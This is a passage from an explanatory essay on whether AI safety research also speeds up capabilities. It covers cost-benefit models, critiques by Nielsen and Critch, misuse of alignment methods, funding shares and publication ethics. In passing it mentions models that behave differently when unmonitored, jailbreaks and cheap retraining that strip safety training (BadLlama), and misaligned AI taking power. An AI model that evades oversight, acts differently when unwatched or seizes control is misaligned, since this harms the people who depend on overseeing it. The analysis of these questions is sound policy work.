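2. How might it speed up general capabilities or the arrival of catastrophic risks?
3. Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
4. Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness or following clear instructions?
5. Among people, does the skill go with general cognitive ability or education?
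6. Does the safety gain come along with, or because of, a gain in other capabilities?

Researchers write short answers to the first two questions and tick a box for each of the others that applies. A tick suggests a capability externality but does not prove one. RLHF would get a tick for helpfulness and following instructions, and process supervision would get one for reasoning. The fifth question is an earlier form of the idea behind the 2024 study, but it uses differences between people, while Ren and colleagues used differences between models.

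Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the questionnaire for adversarial training, which trains an image classifier on pictures subtly altered to fool it. They judged that it improved the balance between safety and capabilities because it made classifiers harder to fool while reducing their accuracy on ordinary pictures and making them more expensive to train. In answer to the second question, they admitted that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models, but they left all four boxes blank because they considered this a one-off improvement and not part of the original work.

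That is a defensible answer, but another reviewer could have ticked a box. The questionnaire also works less well when the benefit to capabilities comes later, through someone else's work. Olsson and colleagues could have left every box blank for their work on induction heads, months before the designers of H3 used it to build a faster language model.

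## Does the overlap make safety research harmful, neutral or more valuable?

A safety project that also speeds up capabilities may be worth doing, or it may do more harm than good. People who agree about how a method such as RLHF changed a model can still disagree about whether the work was justified, because they weigh the speedup in capabilities differently.

### A cost-benefit model

Suppose a project lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by r percentage points but brings dangerous systems forward by t months. People would have used those months to prepare, for example by passing laws, building defences or doing more safety research. If each month of preparation would have lowered the probability by m points, then:

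net benefit = r − t × m

The project helps if r is greater than t × m. If r = 0.5, t = 0.5 and m = 0.3, the lost preparation cancels 0.15 points of the benefit, leaving a net gain of 0.35 points. These numbers are invented, and half a point is a lot for one project. But dividing both r and t by 100 would not change whether the project helps, because for a given m that depends only on the ratio of r to t.

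| Claim about the project | Change to the example | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | – | +0.35 |
| It speeds up AI by about eight weeks | t = 1.8 | −0.04 |
| Others would have done 90% of it by the same date | r = 0.05, t = 0.05 | +0.035 |
| People would waste most of the extra time | m = 0.05 | +0.475 |
| People badly need the extra time | m = 1.2 | −0.10 |
| Delay makes AI more dangerous | m = −0.1 | +0.55 |
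| The method also helps people misuse AI | r = 0.1 | −0.05 |

The dispute between Christiano and his critic over RLHF was largely about t. Christiano's estimate of a few days makes t about 0.1, while the critic's guesses implied up to eight weeks. In this example, that difference is enough to turn a clear benefit into a small loss.

If others would have done the work anyway, the project's benefit and harm both shrink, so it matters less but doesn't change from good to bad. This is a defence of the project only if others would have produced the capabilities without the safety.

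### "A false dichotomy"

Some people think it is a mistake to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has pointed out that civil engineers do not treat keeping bridges up as a separate specialty from building them. He is criticizing AI developers, who he thinks have left out part of their job.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and wrote that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced at its launch that it would approach the two in tandem, advancing capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

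Both companies still depend on the distinction between safety and capabilities research. Altman added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to increase. Nobody can check that ratio, or whether safety is staying "ahead", without measuring both kinds of progress.

The bridge comparison is a good argument for making safety part of every AI project, but a weaker one for treating every improvement as a safety improvement. An engineer can tell a change that strengthens a bridge from one that lets it carry more traffic. A bridge collapse is also obvious, and the builder usually pays for it, whereas an AI company can profit for years from a system whose worst failure would mostly hurt other people.

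OpenAI's practical argument is that researchers learn about safety from real systems. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science that advances through "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems step by step and studying what happens. In the model's terms, OpenAI is claiming that more capable systems increase r. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the company to an oil company that has no regrets about its past, plans no changes now and promises to get everything right later. The comparison is unkind, but there is a real problem because the acceleration happens now, while much of the safety benefit depends on future decisions.

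Altman's statement also contains an argument that acceleration does no harm. According to the text reposted as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, many people at OpenAI think the safest course is for AGI (artificial general intelligence) to arrive soon and then improve slowly. If AI research stalled while chips kept improving, a later breakthrough could immediately use far more compute, and capabilities might jump before anyone could adapt. This is known as a compute overhang. If the argument is right, m is negative, at least for months lost early on.

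The argument for moving faster today assumes that the supply of chips does not depend much on progress in AI. But ChatGPT's success led companies to spend enormous sums on data centres, so faster progress has also increased the compute available for the next jump in capabilities. The argument works better against a pause that stops research while chip production continues.

### When the safer product is the better one

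AE Studio, an American software company that also does alignment research, argued in 2024 for seeking alignment methods that also make AI systems more capable (a "negative alignment tax"), because companies under competitive pressure would adopt them without any law or persuasion.

How widely a method is adopted can matter more than how well it works. Suppose one method would lower the risk by 1 point if every developer used it, but it makes models worse, so the developers who adopt it account for only a tenth of the risk. Its r is 0.1. Another method would lower the risk by only 0.6 points if every developer used it, but it improves the product and reaches 90% of the market, so its r is 0.54. Even if the second method brings dangerous systems forward by half a month, its net benefit at m = 0.3 is 0.39, almost four times that of the first. The first method is better only if a month of preparation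 is worth more than 0.88 points.

One weakness of this argument is that companies already have a reason to pay for profitable methods. A method with a negative tax is more likely to spread and less likely to need help from a charity or a government. The exception is an idea that companies have overlooked or consider too speculative.

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, raises a more serious problem in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Developers have little reason to release a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do what anyone wants. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful, and the incentive to release it becomes huge well before anyone can trust it. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger".

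If he is right, r, the return on each improvement in alignment, isn't fixed. The first improvements could raise the risk by getting unreliable systems into use, and later ones could lower it by making those systems trustworthy. A method that makes a model pleasant to talk to would then be much less valuable than its popularity suggests, unless it also helps developers get past the stage where systems are in use but unreliable.

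### Nielsen's case against alignment work

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, has made the fullest case that the overlap is harmful. In 2023 he described a dilemma for anyone who worries that AI could cause human extinction. Alignment work may be the only way to build safe systems, but it also brings dangerous ones sooner. He compared alignment techniques to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so the mechanism helps make the weapon worth having.

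Two years later he had mostly settled on one side of the dilemma. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that people worry too much about whether artificial superintelligence (ASI) will escape human control. What matters more, he thinks, is how much destructive power it will make available to anyone. His argument has four steps:

1. A deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and harm. Superintelligent AI could discover cheap ways to cause mass death, such as an engineered virus, that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find or never found.
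2. An aligned system may refuse to help, but somebody else can build or retrain one that won't. Nielsen cites researchers who spent a few hundred dollars on retraining an openly available model and made it far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.
3. Alignment therefore leaves the main danger in place. Meanwhile it makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments, which brings the danger closer.
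4. Companies will pay for alignment because their customers want it. Nobody has a similar commercial reason to pay for better laws, institutions and defences, so society gets too little of them.

In terms of the model, Nielsen thinks alignment work has a small r and a substantial t, and that m is high because institutions adapt slowly. He admits he cannot prove the first step. He offers fire as a counterexample to many people's certainty that nothing cheap could be so destructive. One person can start a fire for free, and it can cause many deaths and billions of dollars in damage. Protecting people from fire takes building codes and fire services as well as safer matches, and he thinks superintelligence will likewise need changes in the world around it.

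In a postscript from June 2025, Nielsen responds to readers who thought he wanted AI to remain unaligned. He says alignment is one part of making AI safe, as arm strength is one part of swimming, and that someone who trains only their arms will eventually swim worse. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up governance and defences elsewhere. By that test, he favours work on governance, new institutions, and a pause or slowdown. He concedes that this work will rely more and more on AI, and so will probably strengthen the same companies.

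His harshest claim is that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad. He adds that he desperately hopes he is wrong.

This claim doesn't fit well with Nielsen's point that the market supplies alignment anyway. If companies would have hired someone else to do the same work, a researcher who joins them adds little to safety but also does little to speed up AI progress. That is a good reason to work on something else, but it makes the researcher's contribution closer to wasted than harmful. To show harm, Nielsen would need cases where researchers sped up progress more than their replacements would have. Inventing a widely used method like RLHF might be one such case, but being the hundredth person to refine it probably isn't.

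Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, objected that a single superintelligent system may end up in control of the world, in which case everything would depend on whether it was aligned. Nielsen replied that plenty of alignment work would still be done, and that the focus on alignment has so far probably brought such a system closer. Other critics say that better laws and defences can only delay the danger, while an aligned superintelligence could provide lasting protection, perhaps by refusing to develop any technology that human institutions cannot handle. Nielsen answers that unless one organisation becomes totally dominant, rivals will build systems that pursue conflicting aims.

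Both sides treat alignment as one kind of work. Companies have a strong commercial reason to make a chatbot polite and helpful, because customers notice when it is not. They have less commercial reason to find out whether a model would behave differently if its input suggested that nobody was monitoring it, because customers may never see the difference. Nielsen is probably right that the market will supply the first kind of work. His argument is much less convincing for the second, which also does less to make the product attractive.

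### Choosing between projects

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend differential progress. Its appeal is that a researcher can choose their next project without deciding whether alignment work as a whole is harmful.

The model shows when this advice matters. Suppose project A is the original example, with r = 0.5 and t = 0.5, while project B has a smaller benefit of r = 0.3 but does not speed up AI at all. The two are equal at m = 0.4. A is better below that (0.35 to 0.30 at m = 0.3), and B is better above it (0.30 to 0.25 at m = 0.5). Someone who refuses any work with a capability externality would always choose B, and in this example would never lose much. If B's benefit were only 0.05, though, the same rule would give up most of the available safety.

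Nobody knows r or t in advance, and benchmark correlations do not measure them. Researchers have to guess, and their guesses will tend to follow their temperament, so optimists will take on projects that speed up AI too much and cautious people will pass up useful ones. Asking several people with different views to estimate both values for the same project would help a little, but not with errors they all share.

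### Who uses the research?

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has worked on extinction risk for more than a decade, thinks even this approach is not demanding enough. In 2024 he argued that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. He objected to treating the line between safety and capabilities as the line between what helps humanity and what brings powerful AI closer.

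Critch gave three reasons for keeping these questions apart. First, advances in alignment almost always speed up AI, because companies immediately use them to ship products. Second, some advances in safety make humanity less safe, because people misuse them. Third, speeding up AI can sometimes make humanity safer, for instance by avoiding a compute overhang. He was glad that OpenAI had released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public understand what was coming.

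In BadLlama, a project often praised as safety research, researchers showed how cheaply they could strip the safety training from Llama, a model that Meta had released openly. Because they published the result, governments and other developers learned that such training offers little protection once anyone can download a model. If a careless company had done the same technical work in secret, it would have gained a way to remove safeguards and nobody else would have learned anything.

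Some readers thought Critch was attacking a position that few people hold. Most safety researchers believe only that their work will probably help, and that can be enough to justify it. If a method has an 80% chance of lowering the risk by 0.6 points and a 20% chance of raising it by 0.4, its expected r is 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.40, so a researcher can accept everything Critch says about misuse and still go ahead.

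Critch advises thinking through how particular companies and governments will apply a result, but admits that he has no simple rule. This makes his position hard to refute and also hard to use, since predicting what other people will do with an idea may be even less reliable than predicting whether it will work. His advice is most useful when the likely user is known, as when a researcher is deciding whether to join a particular company.

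### When alignment helps the wrong people

Misuse is a separate worry from acceleration. A method that doesn't make dangerous AI arrive any sooner could still help a dictator or a terrorist control the AI they have. In the model, such misuse reduces r directly, whatever the values of t and m.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a tradeoff between the risks of misalignment and misuse in future AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work. Such a system may take power from humanity if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned with a small group, that group may use it to dominate everyone else. Catastrophic misuse seems to require at least some alignment, because a system that ignored its operators' goals would be no use for carrying out their plans.

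They then explain how this could happen with current methods. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The first two qualities make a model more useful to a criminal, and only harmlessness makes it less useful. But users can often get around harmlessness training with carefully written prompts, and anyone who can retrain the model can remove it cheaply. Developers can also use the same methods to give a model new goals. Bai and colleagues had acknowledged that Constitutional AI makes it easier to train harmful systems as well as good ones.

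Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the tradeoff is inevitable. An AI aligned with everyone's interests, not just its operators', would have no reason to help one group oppress another. A very capable system might also resist misuse if its developers had given it that goal. However, many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or change its goals, and this would make it easier for a new owner to redirect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more confident about social measures, such as easing competition between developers and requiring outside risk assessments, because these could reduce both takeover and misuse.

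Their argument is mostly about systems that do not exist yet, but Ball and Hackemann (2026) say in *Position* that governments and companies already use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. They match each stage of building a model to reported cases of such use.

| Where the control happens | What it requires | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The full training process and a great deal of compute | Chinese companies filter out text that violates "core socialist values" |
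| Training after pretraining | Access to the model's parameters and moderate compute | China's internet regulator requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party |
| The running model | Control of the service and little compute | The Chinese model Yi-large wrote an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then replaced it with a refusal |

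Ball and Hackemann's examples include a private company as well as governments. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and its political tone soon shifted. Changes to its system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation, appear to have caused the shift.

These cases show that censors use the methods, but not how much that use depends on alignment research. Governments filtered keywords long before language models existed, and writing "avoid this topic" in a system prompt takes no research. Training a model to refuse reliably across thousands of differently worded questions relies more on alignment research. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can also ban a model it dislikes. They want alignment research to continue, because unaligned models have already been linked to suicides and would make it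 easier to commit crimes. They recommend tests for censorship, more openness about how companies align their models, and enough competition for users to have a choice.

Robustness research shows how hard it is to say whom a method helps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list robustness among the approaches least likely to increase misuse, because a model that resists manipulative prompts is harder for criminals to exploit. But Ball and Hackemann describe an opposing view in which jailbreaks are a safeguard for freedom, much like the software people use to get around internet blocks. Whether a model that nobody can jailbreak is an improvement depends on who set its rules, because it protects the public from harmful users but also stops the public from getting around a censor's restrictions.

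### Does safety research need frontier models?

Safety research advances capabilities most, as a side effect, when it involves building a frontier model to study. Anthropic defended this practice in its 2023 statement of strategy, arguing that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It concluded that an organisation trying to solve these problems needs frontier models and must care about safety.

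Progress in safety may depend on progress in capabilities, since some safety methods, such as debate and Constitutional AI, need fairly capable models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that more capable systems can do some of the safety research themselves, but argues that racing undermines this research. The paper is about races between countries, though most of its points also apply to companies.

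They argue that faster progress gives safety researchers better models but less time to study each one. If AI develops twice as fast, each generation of models is the best available for only half as long, so researchers have half as long to learn from it before a more dangerous one replaces it.

They also point out that much safety research measures danger, which is useful only if someone can act on the result. They borrow Carlsmith's distinction between a developer's safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and its capability frontier, the level it has reached. Suppose tests show that the frontier is at level 6 and the safety range ends at level 5. A company that can stop will stop, but one that feels it has to keep up with its rivals will carry on even though it knows it is in danger.

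The model can represent the case for a company like Anthropic. Suppose its frontier models allow safety research worth 2 points, and its competition brings dangerous systems forward by 3 months. The net benefit is 1.1 points at m = 0.3, but there is a net loss of 0.4 points at m = 0.8. Anthropic's defenders can argue that the 3-month estimate is too high because rivals would have built similar models anyway. Its critics can argue that the 2-point estimate is too high because researchers could have studied those rivals' models. If researchers could have gained 1.5 of the 2 points that way, building Anthropic's models added only 0.5, and the company did more harm than good even at m = 0.3.

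Critics make a strong point that safety researchers can need a frontier model without needing to build one. METR tests models that it did not train, and much of Anthropic's own research on automated safety work used small open models. But outsiders depend on companies for access, and a company can refuse to let them retrain a model or examine its internal activity. The argument for building frontier models is therefore stronger for research that needs this deeper access than for research that outsiders could do with ordinary access or an open model.

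Some critics accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. In the model, this accusation is mainly about t. It is especially serious for self-improving AI because each system could shorten the time before the next. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope such systems will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear that alignment will not keep up with other capabilities. A breakthrough would mean a very large r, but the systems would have to produce it when people have the least time to check their work.

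In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, which also affects r. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, a company's danger tests lose much of their value when it no longer promises to stop based on the results. The usual defence is that a company that pauses alone gives up its influence and research while its rivals continue, so the world gains very little time. That is plausible if the rivals are close behind, and it supports a pause that binds all the companies. But it does not show that the company's own safety research outweighs the acceleration it causes.

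## How do funders and companies decide what counts as safety work?

Funders and companies have to decide what to pay for even if the argument about the overlap between safety and capabilities research is never settled. Many people want a larger share of the money spent on safety. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Its 25 authors include Stuart Russell and David Krueger, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

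They described this third as comparable to what the same organisations spend on capabilities. If so, roughly another third must go to neither, perhaps to product development, and a company would have to draw two boundaries to know whether it had met the target.

Their long list of safety work includes honesty, robustness, interpretability, reducing bias, tests for dangerous capabilities, and defences against cyberattacks and biological threats that use AI. They argue that training bigger models with more compute will not solve any of these problems. But they also note that some aspects of robustness do improve as models grow, so even a single item on the list can involve both safety and capabilities work.

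### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen sources who said that the team never received close to this amount and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 report in *The New Yorker*, puts the team's share at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

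OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, a team that received 1–2% in its first year would still have been on schedule when OpenAI closed it.

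The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units, so the company owed the team 20 and delivered 5 a year for four years. If OpenAI used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that, the team's share would fall from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, then 1.25%. OpenAI would have kept its promise by giving the team less than 3% of the compute it used over the four years.

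OpenAI later denied that it had promised the compute to this team, and described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety. Under that description, safety work elsewhere in the company also counts towards the pledge, which makes it much easier to meet. After Leike left, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out an approach that put more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. A company that makes this change can close its best-known safety team and still truthfully report higher safety spending.

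### One budget, several answers

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on research. The figures are invented, but most large AI developers do all of these things.

| Activity | Spending | Safety share if the company counts this row and every row above it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and tests for deception | $50 million | 5% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | $50 million | 10% |
| Filters and monitoring to prevent misuse | $70 million | 17% |
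| RLHF | $130 million | 30% |
| Pretraining, reasoning training and efficiency | $700 million | – |

A critic could say that the company spends 5% on safety, its press office could say 30%, and both figures would be accurate. The list by Bengio and colleagues clearly covers the first two rows and probably the third. It might also cover RLHF, since it includes honesty and the "ethical use" of AI.

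Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the hardest item to classify. A company could count only the part of the training data that concerns harm, but this would miss some of the safety gains. InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, even though the contractors who labeled its training data had put helpfulness first.

Even the last row's classification is debatable. Anthropic says that some safety research requires frontier models, so a company could reasonably count part of the cost of building them as safety. If it counted a tenth of the last row this way, its safety share would rise to 37% and it would meet the one-third target without moving any researchers to safety work.

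The share of a company's resources that goes to safety also depends on whether it is measured in researchers or computing power. Safety experiments often need less compute than capabilities experiments, so a company with a fifth of its researchers in safety might give them only a fiftieth of its chips. Anyone who wanted to legally require a minimum share would first have to choose the unit and decide which activities count as safety work.

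A spending target is therefore a poor way to compare companies, but it could still help outsiders follow one company over time. The company would have to publish the rows as well as the total, and keep the definitions fixed. Outsiders would then see whether the total rose because the first row grew or because the company had started to count RLHF.

### Counting papers

Companies rarely publish budgets like this one, so people count research papers instead. The Emerging Technology Observatory, or ETO, a project at Georgetown University, runs one of the largest counts. It defines safety research as work focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world conditions, with minimal harmful side effects. The count works as follows:

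1. Staff read a sample of articles and label each one as safety research or not.
2. ETO writes simple rules, many of them based on keywords, that predict these labels. It keeps a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it flags really are about safety.
3. The rules label a much larger set of articles, and ETO trains a classifier on the result.
4. The classifier goes through all the English-language AI articles in ETO's database.

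ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of AI research. The number per year grew by 312%, but the rest of the field grew too.

ETO's latest data, which cover 2019 to 2024, include 11,829 safety articles with American authors. These are 21% of all safety articles, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO has not updated its figure for safety's share of all AI research, but ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine make up roughly 10% of the field. That implies about 2 million AI articles, so safety's share is a little under 3%. Some of the apparent rise from 2% may come from improvements to the database between the two counts.

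When the share is this low, small classification errors can greatly inflate the count of safety articles. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the other articles, it would add about 19,000 articles to the count, a third of the safety articles it reports. ETO warns that the classifier produces some false positives and that its figures are estimates.

ETO's definition matters at least as much. It is deliberately broad, covering explainability, bias, fairness and AI that works well with people. Someone who cares only about catastrophic risks would count far fewer articles. But the definition also leaves out research agendas, so it probably excludes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that did much to shape the early technical field.

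ETO also roughly screens out capabilities work. Its definition excludes general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, and an article is less likely to qualify if it presents benchmark gains as the main evidence of its value. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI's paper on process supervision, would probably not qualify because its main result was a higher score in maths, even though its researchers considered it alignment work.

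Counts for individual companies are even weaker evidence. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The share classified as safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, but Anthropic may just have started writing more about its products. The analysis also counts a short post the same as a year of research, and the companies choose the titles.

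### What funders ask

Grant-makers have to judge a project before there is a paper to classify. The strictest written rule is the Center for AI Safety's, which covers its own research. The center, whose researchers led the 2024 study of safetywashing, does not pursue work that improves safety by improving general capabilities.

The argument for the rule is that capabilities researchers will supply that kind of safety anyway. But the rule depends on how the safety gain comes about, so it can miss capability gains that occur separately. It would probably have allowed both RLHF, which lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests, and the work on induction heads.

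The US National Science Foundation adopted a similar rule in 2023 for a $20 million programme on the safety of machine-learning systems. The rule excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on ordinary measures such as accuracy.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* sets the limits of a call for research on groups of interacting AI agents. It excludes work aimed mainly at making agents more capable "in the absence of a clear safety motivation". Even with such a motivation, work is "out of scope regardless of framing" if its main contribution is a system that performs a task better and the safety analysis is secondary or came afterwards. The foundation also excludes commercial product development, because it wants to fund work that markets would not do.

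Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, helped to pay for the National Science Foundation's programme but did not include such a rule in its own programme. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. The accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), sets criteria for each area, and none of the criteria concerns capability externalities.

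In several places in the guide, though, the foundation considers what would happen without the grant. For research on misbehaving models, it wants cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal rather than cases where the model merely gets confused, because it expects developers to fix confusion as they make models more capable. For research on models that do more of their reasoning in readable text, it wants proposals that go further than companies already have reason to go. These criteria address half of the problem of differential progress, since they help the foundation avoid paying for safety gains that would have come anyway but do not cover what the project would add to capabilities.

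In other places the guide welcomes such additions. It suggests using interpretability to get the best possible performance out of a model during testing, and says that strong versions could act as "capability augmentation". It invites small-scale studies of in-context learning, the subject of the work on induction heads, and says they could advance understanding of learning in general. It also prefers new approaches to alignment that have some chance of matching current methods in their use of compute. This preference is reasonable if the funder wants companies to adopt the results, but odd if it also worries about speeding those companies up.

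Open Philanthropy's separate *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations funds new benchmarks of what AI agents can do. The benchmarks must be relevant to global catastrophes. They must also be difficult and valid measures of the skill in question, two qualities that developers also want in benchmarks.

In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the UK's AI Security Institute asks whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. Its written criteria don't address whether the research could also advance AI capabilities. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), applicants sent in dozens of questions, including ones about overheads, start dates and intellectual property, but none about capability gains.

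The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says that the scheme's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The scheme's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Companies could apply, and the scheme offers venture capital for commercial alignment products. When the UK government announced the scheme, it argued that solving alignment would remove a barrier to AI adoption and keep Britain competitive. A funder with that aim has no reason to reject a safety method because it also makes AI more useful.

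None of these criteria would reliably catch a method that makes a model easier to misuse without making it more capable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment techniques do this.

### Relabelling

Safety funding gives researchers a reason to describe their work as safety research. Open Philanthropy asked for a first application of 300 words, and the UK AI Security Institute allowed 500 words for the description of the problem. Applicants can mostly just state an aim in that space, and the aim is the easiest part of a project to relabel as safety research.

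Researchers can relabel capabilities work as safety work in good faith. Someone who wants to improve a model's reasoning can argue that clearer reasoning is easier for people to check. OpenAI researchers made much the same argument for process supervision and seem to have believed it. A funder who looks only for insincere applicants would therefore miss many of the projects that mainly add to capabilities.

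Asking applicants whether their work might also advance capabilities helps only a little. They know which answer the funder wants, and an honest applicant who admits that it might may lose to one who has not thought about it. A funder could reject every project that might plausibly benefit capabilities, but that would also exclude a lot of useful work.

The harm from a strict screen depends on whether the funder is short of money or short of good proposals. Suppose a funder receives 100 applications of equal size, 80 of them useful safety projects and 20 relabelled capabilities projects. A strict screen rejects 18 of the capabilities projects, but also 32 of the safety projects.

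| | No screen | Strict screen |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that remain | 80 useful, 20 relabelled | 48 useful, 2 relabelled |
| Useful projects funded, with money for 100 | 80 | 48 |
| Useful projects funded, with money for 50 | 40 | 48 |

The last row assumes that the funder cannot otherwise tell the projects apart and picks at random. If the funder can support every applicant, the strict screen excludes 32 useful projects along with 18 bad ones. If it can support only half, the screen increases the number of useful projects funded, because every relabelled project would have taken another applicant's place.

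Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that it could spend substantially more than $40 million if it received enough good applications. A funder in that position has little reason to screen strictly for capabilities projects relabelled as safety work, unless those projects do real harm. Most of them probably do not, because one grant adds very little to what companies already spend on capabilities. The exception is a project that develops an idea companies have overlooked, as many had overlooked training on human feedback in 2017.

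The example also assumes that the 32 rejected projects are no better than the 48 that pass. They may well be better, because a strict screen tends to remove methods with a negative alignment tax, and companies are most likely to adopt those methods.

Funders could get better information by asking for it once the work is under way. The UK AI Security Institute usually pays researchers monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. A funder with this arrangement could require each report to include safety and capabilities scores from before and after the work, and could stop paying for a project that raised only the capabilities score. This would work for new training methods, which produce a testable model, but it would not have worked for the research on induction heads, which produced no improved model.

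## Should safety findings be published if they can also improve capabilities?

When a safety project succeeds, the researchers and their employer have to decide whether to publish the results. Publication lets other developers adopt the method and lets outsiders check that it works. But if the method also improves capabilities, readers can use it for that purpose and ignore its safety uses.

Suppose a method would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point if every developer used it, and the company that invented it accounts for a fifth of the risk. If the company keeps the method to itself, the probability falls by 0.2 points. If publication leads developers responsible for another two-fifths of the risk to adopt it, the probability falls by 0.6 points. Publication therefore reduces the risk by an extra 0.4 points, minus any risk it adds by speeding up AI development.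 If each month of preparation would have lowered the risk by 0.3 points, publishing is worthwhile as long as it brings dangerous systems forward by less than about 1.3 months. This calculation leaves out what the company loses by helping its competitors, which often affects the decision more than the risk does.

### When disclosure helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out when publishing research that could be misused helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. The same two conditions limit what defenders gain, but their gain also depends on how many people will start working on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

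Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight helps skilled groups that had nearly found it themselves, code helps less skilled groups, and a trained model helps people who could not afford to train their own.

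The case for disclosure is strong for software flaws, because a company can usually write a fix and send it to users within weeks. It is weaker for locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system. The case is weaker still for nuclear weapons, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

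Shevlane and Dafoe thought that the weaknesses AI exploits were often hard to fix, like those in physical locks. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, for example, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, though they did not count the wider benefits of open science.

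Even the software comparison has become less reassuring. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes fixing a flaw in an open-source web library. Within minutes of the proposed fix becoming public, Madhavapeddy's server logs showed probes that matched the flaw. Madhavapeddy's AI agents could also find the exploit from a rough idea of the flaw. Agents like these bring less skilled attackers into the Goldilocks zone.

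Leaving the code out of an AI paper may likewise protect less than it once did, because Anthropic's research agents could cheaply turn published methods into working training code. The comparison is imperfect, because an attacker can test an exploit in seconds, while testing an idea for a stronger model can take a lot of compute.

The framework was built for deliberate misuse, but an appendix extends it to careless use, and that version fits capability externalities better. The same company can be both attacker and defender in these cases, because a developer who reads a safety paper may use the safety method, the capability gain, or both. The effect of publication therefore depends partly on which is easier to use without the other.

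Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same result. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This conflicts with the usual way of measuring differential progress, which compares a project with what others would have done anyway. If all researchers rely on the excuse, they will all publish, but one who holds back alone may only delay the result by a few months. Their question therefore works best when the field might adopt a shared rule.

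### GPT-2's staged release

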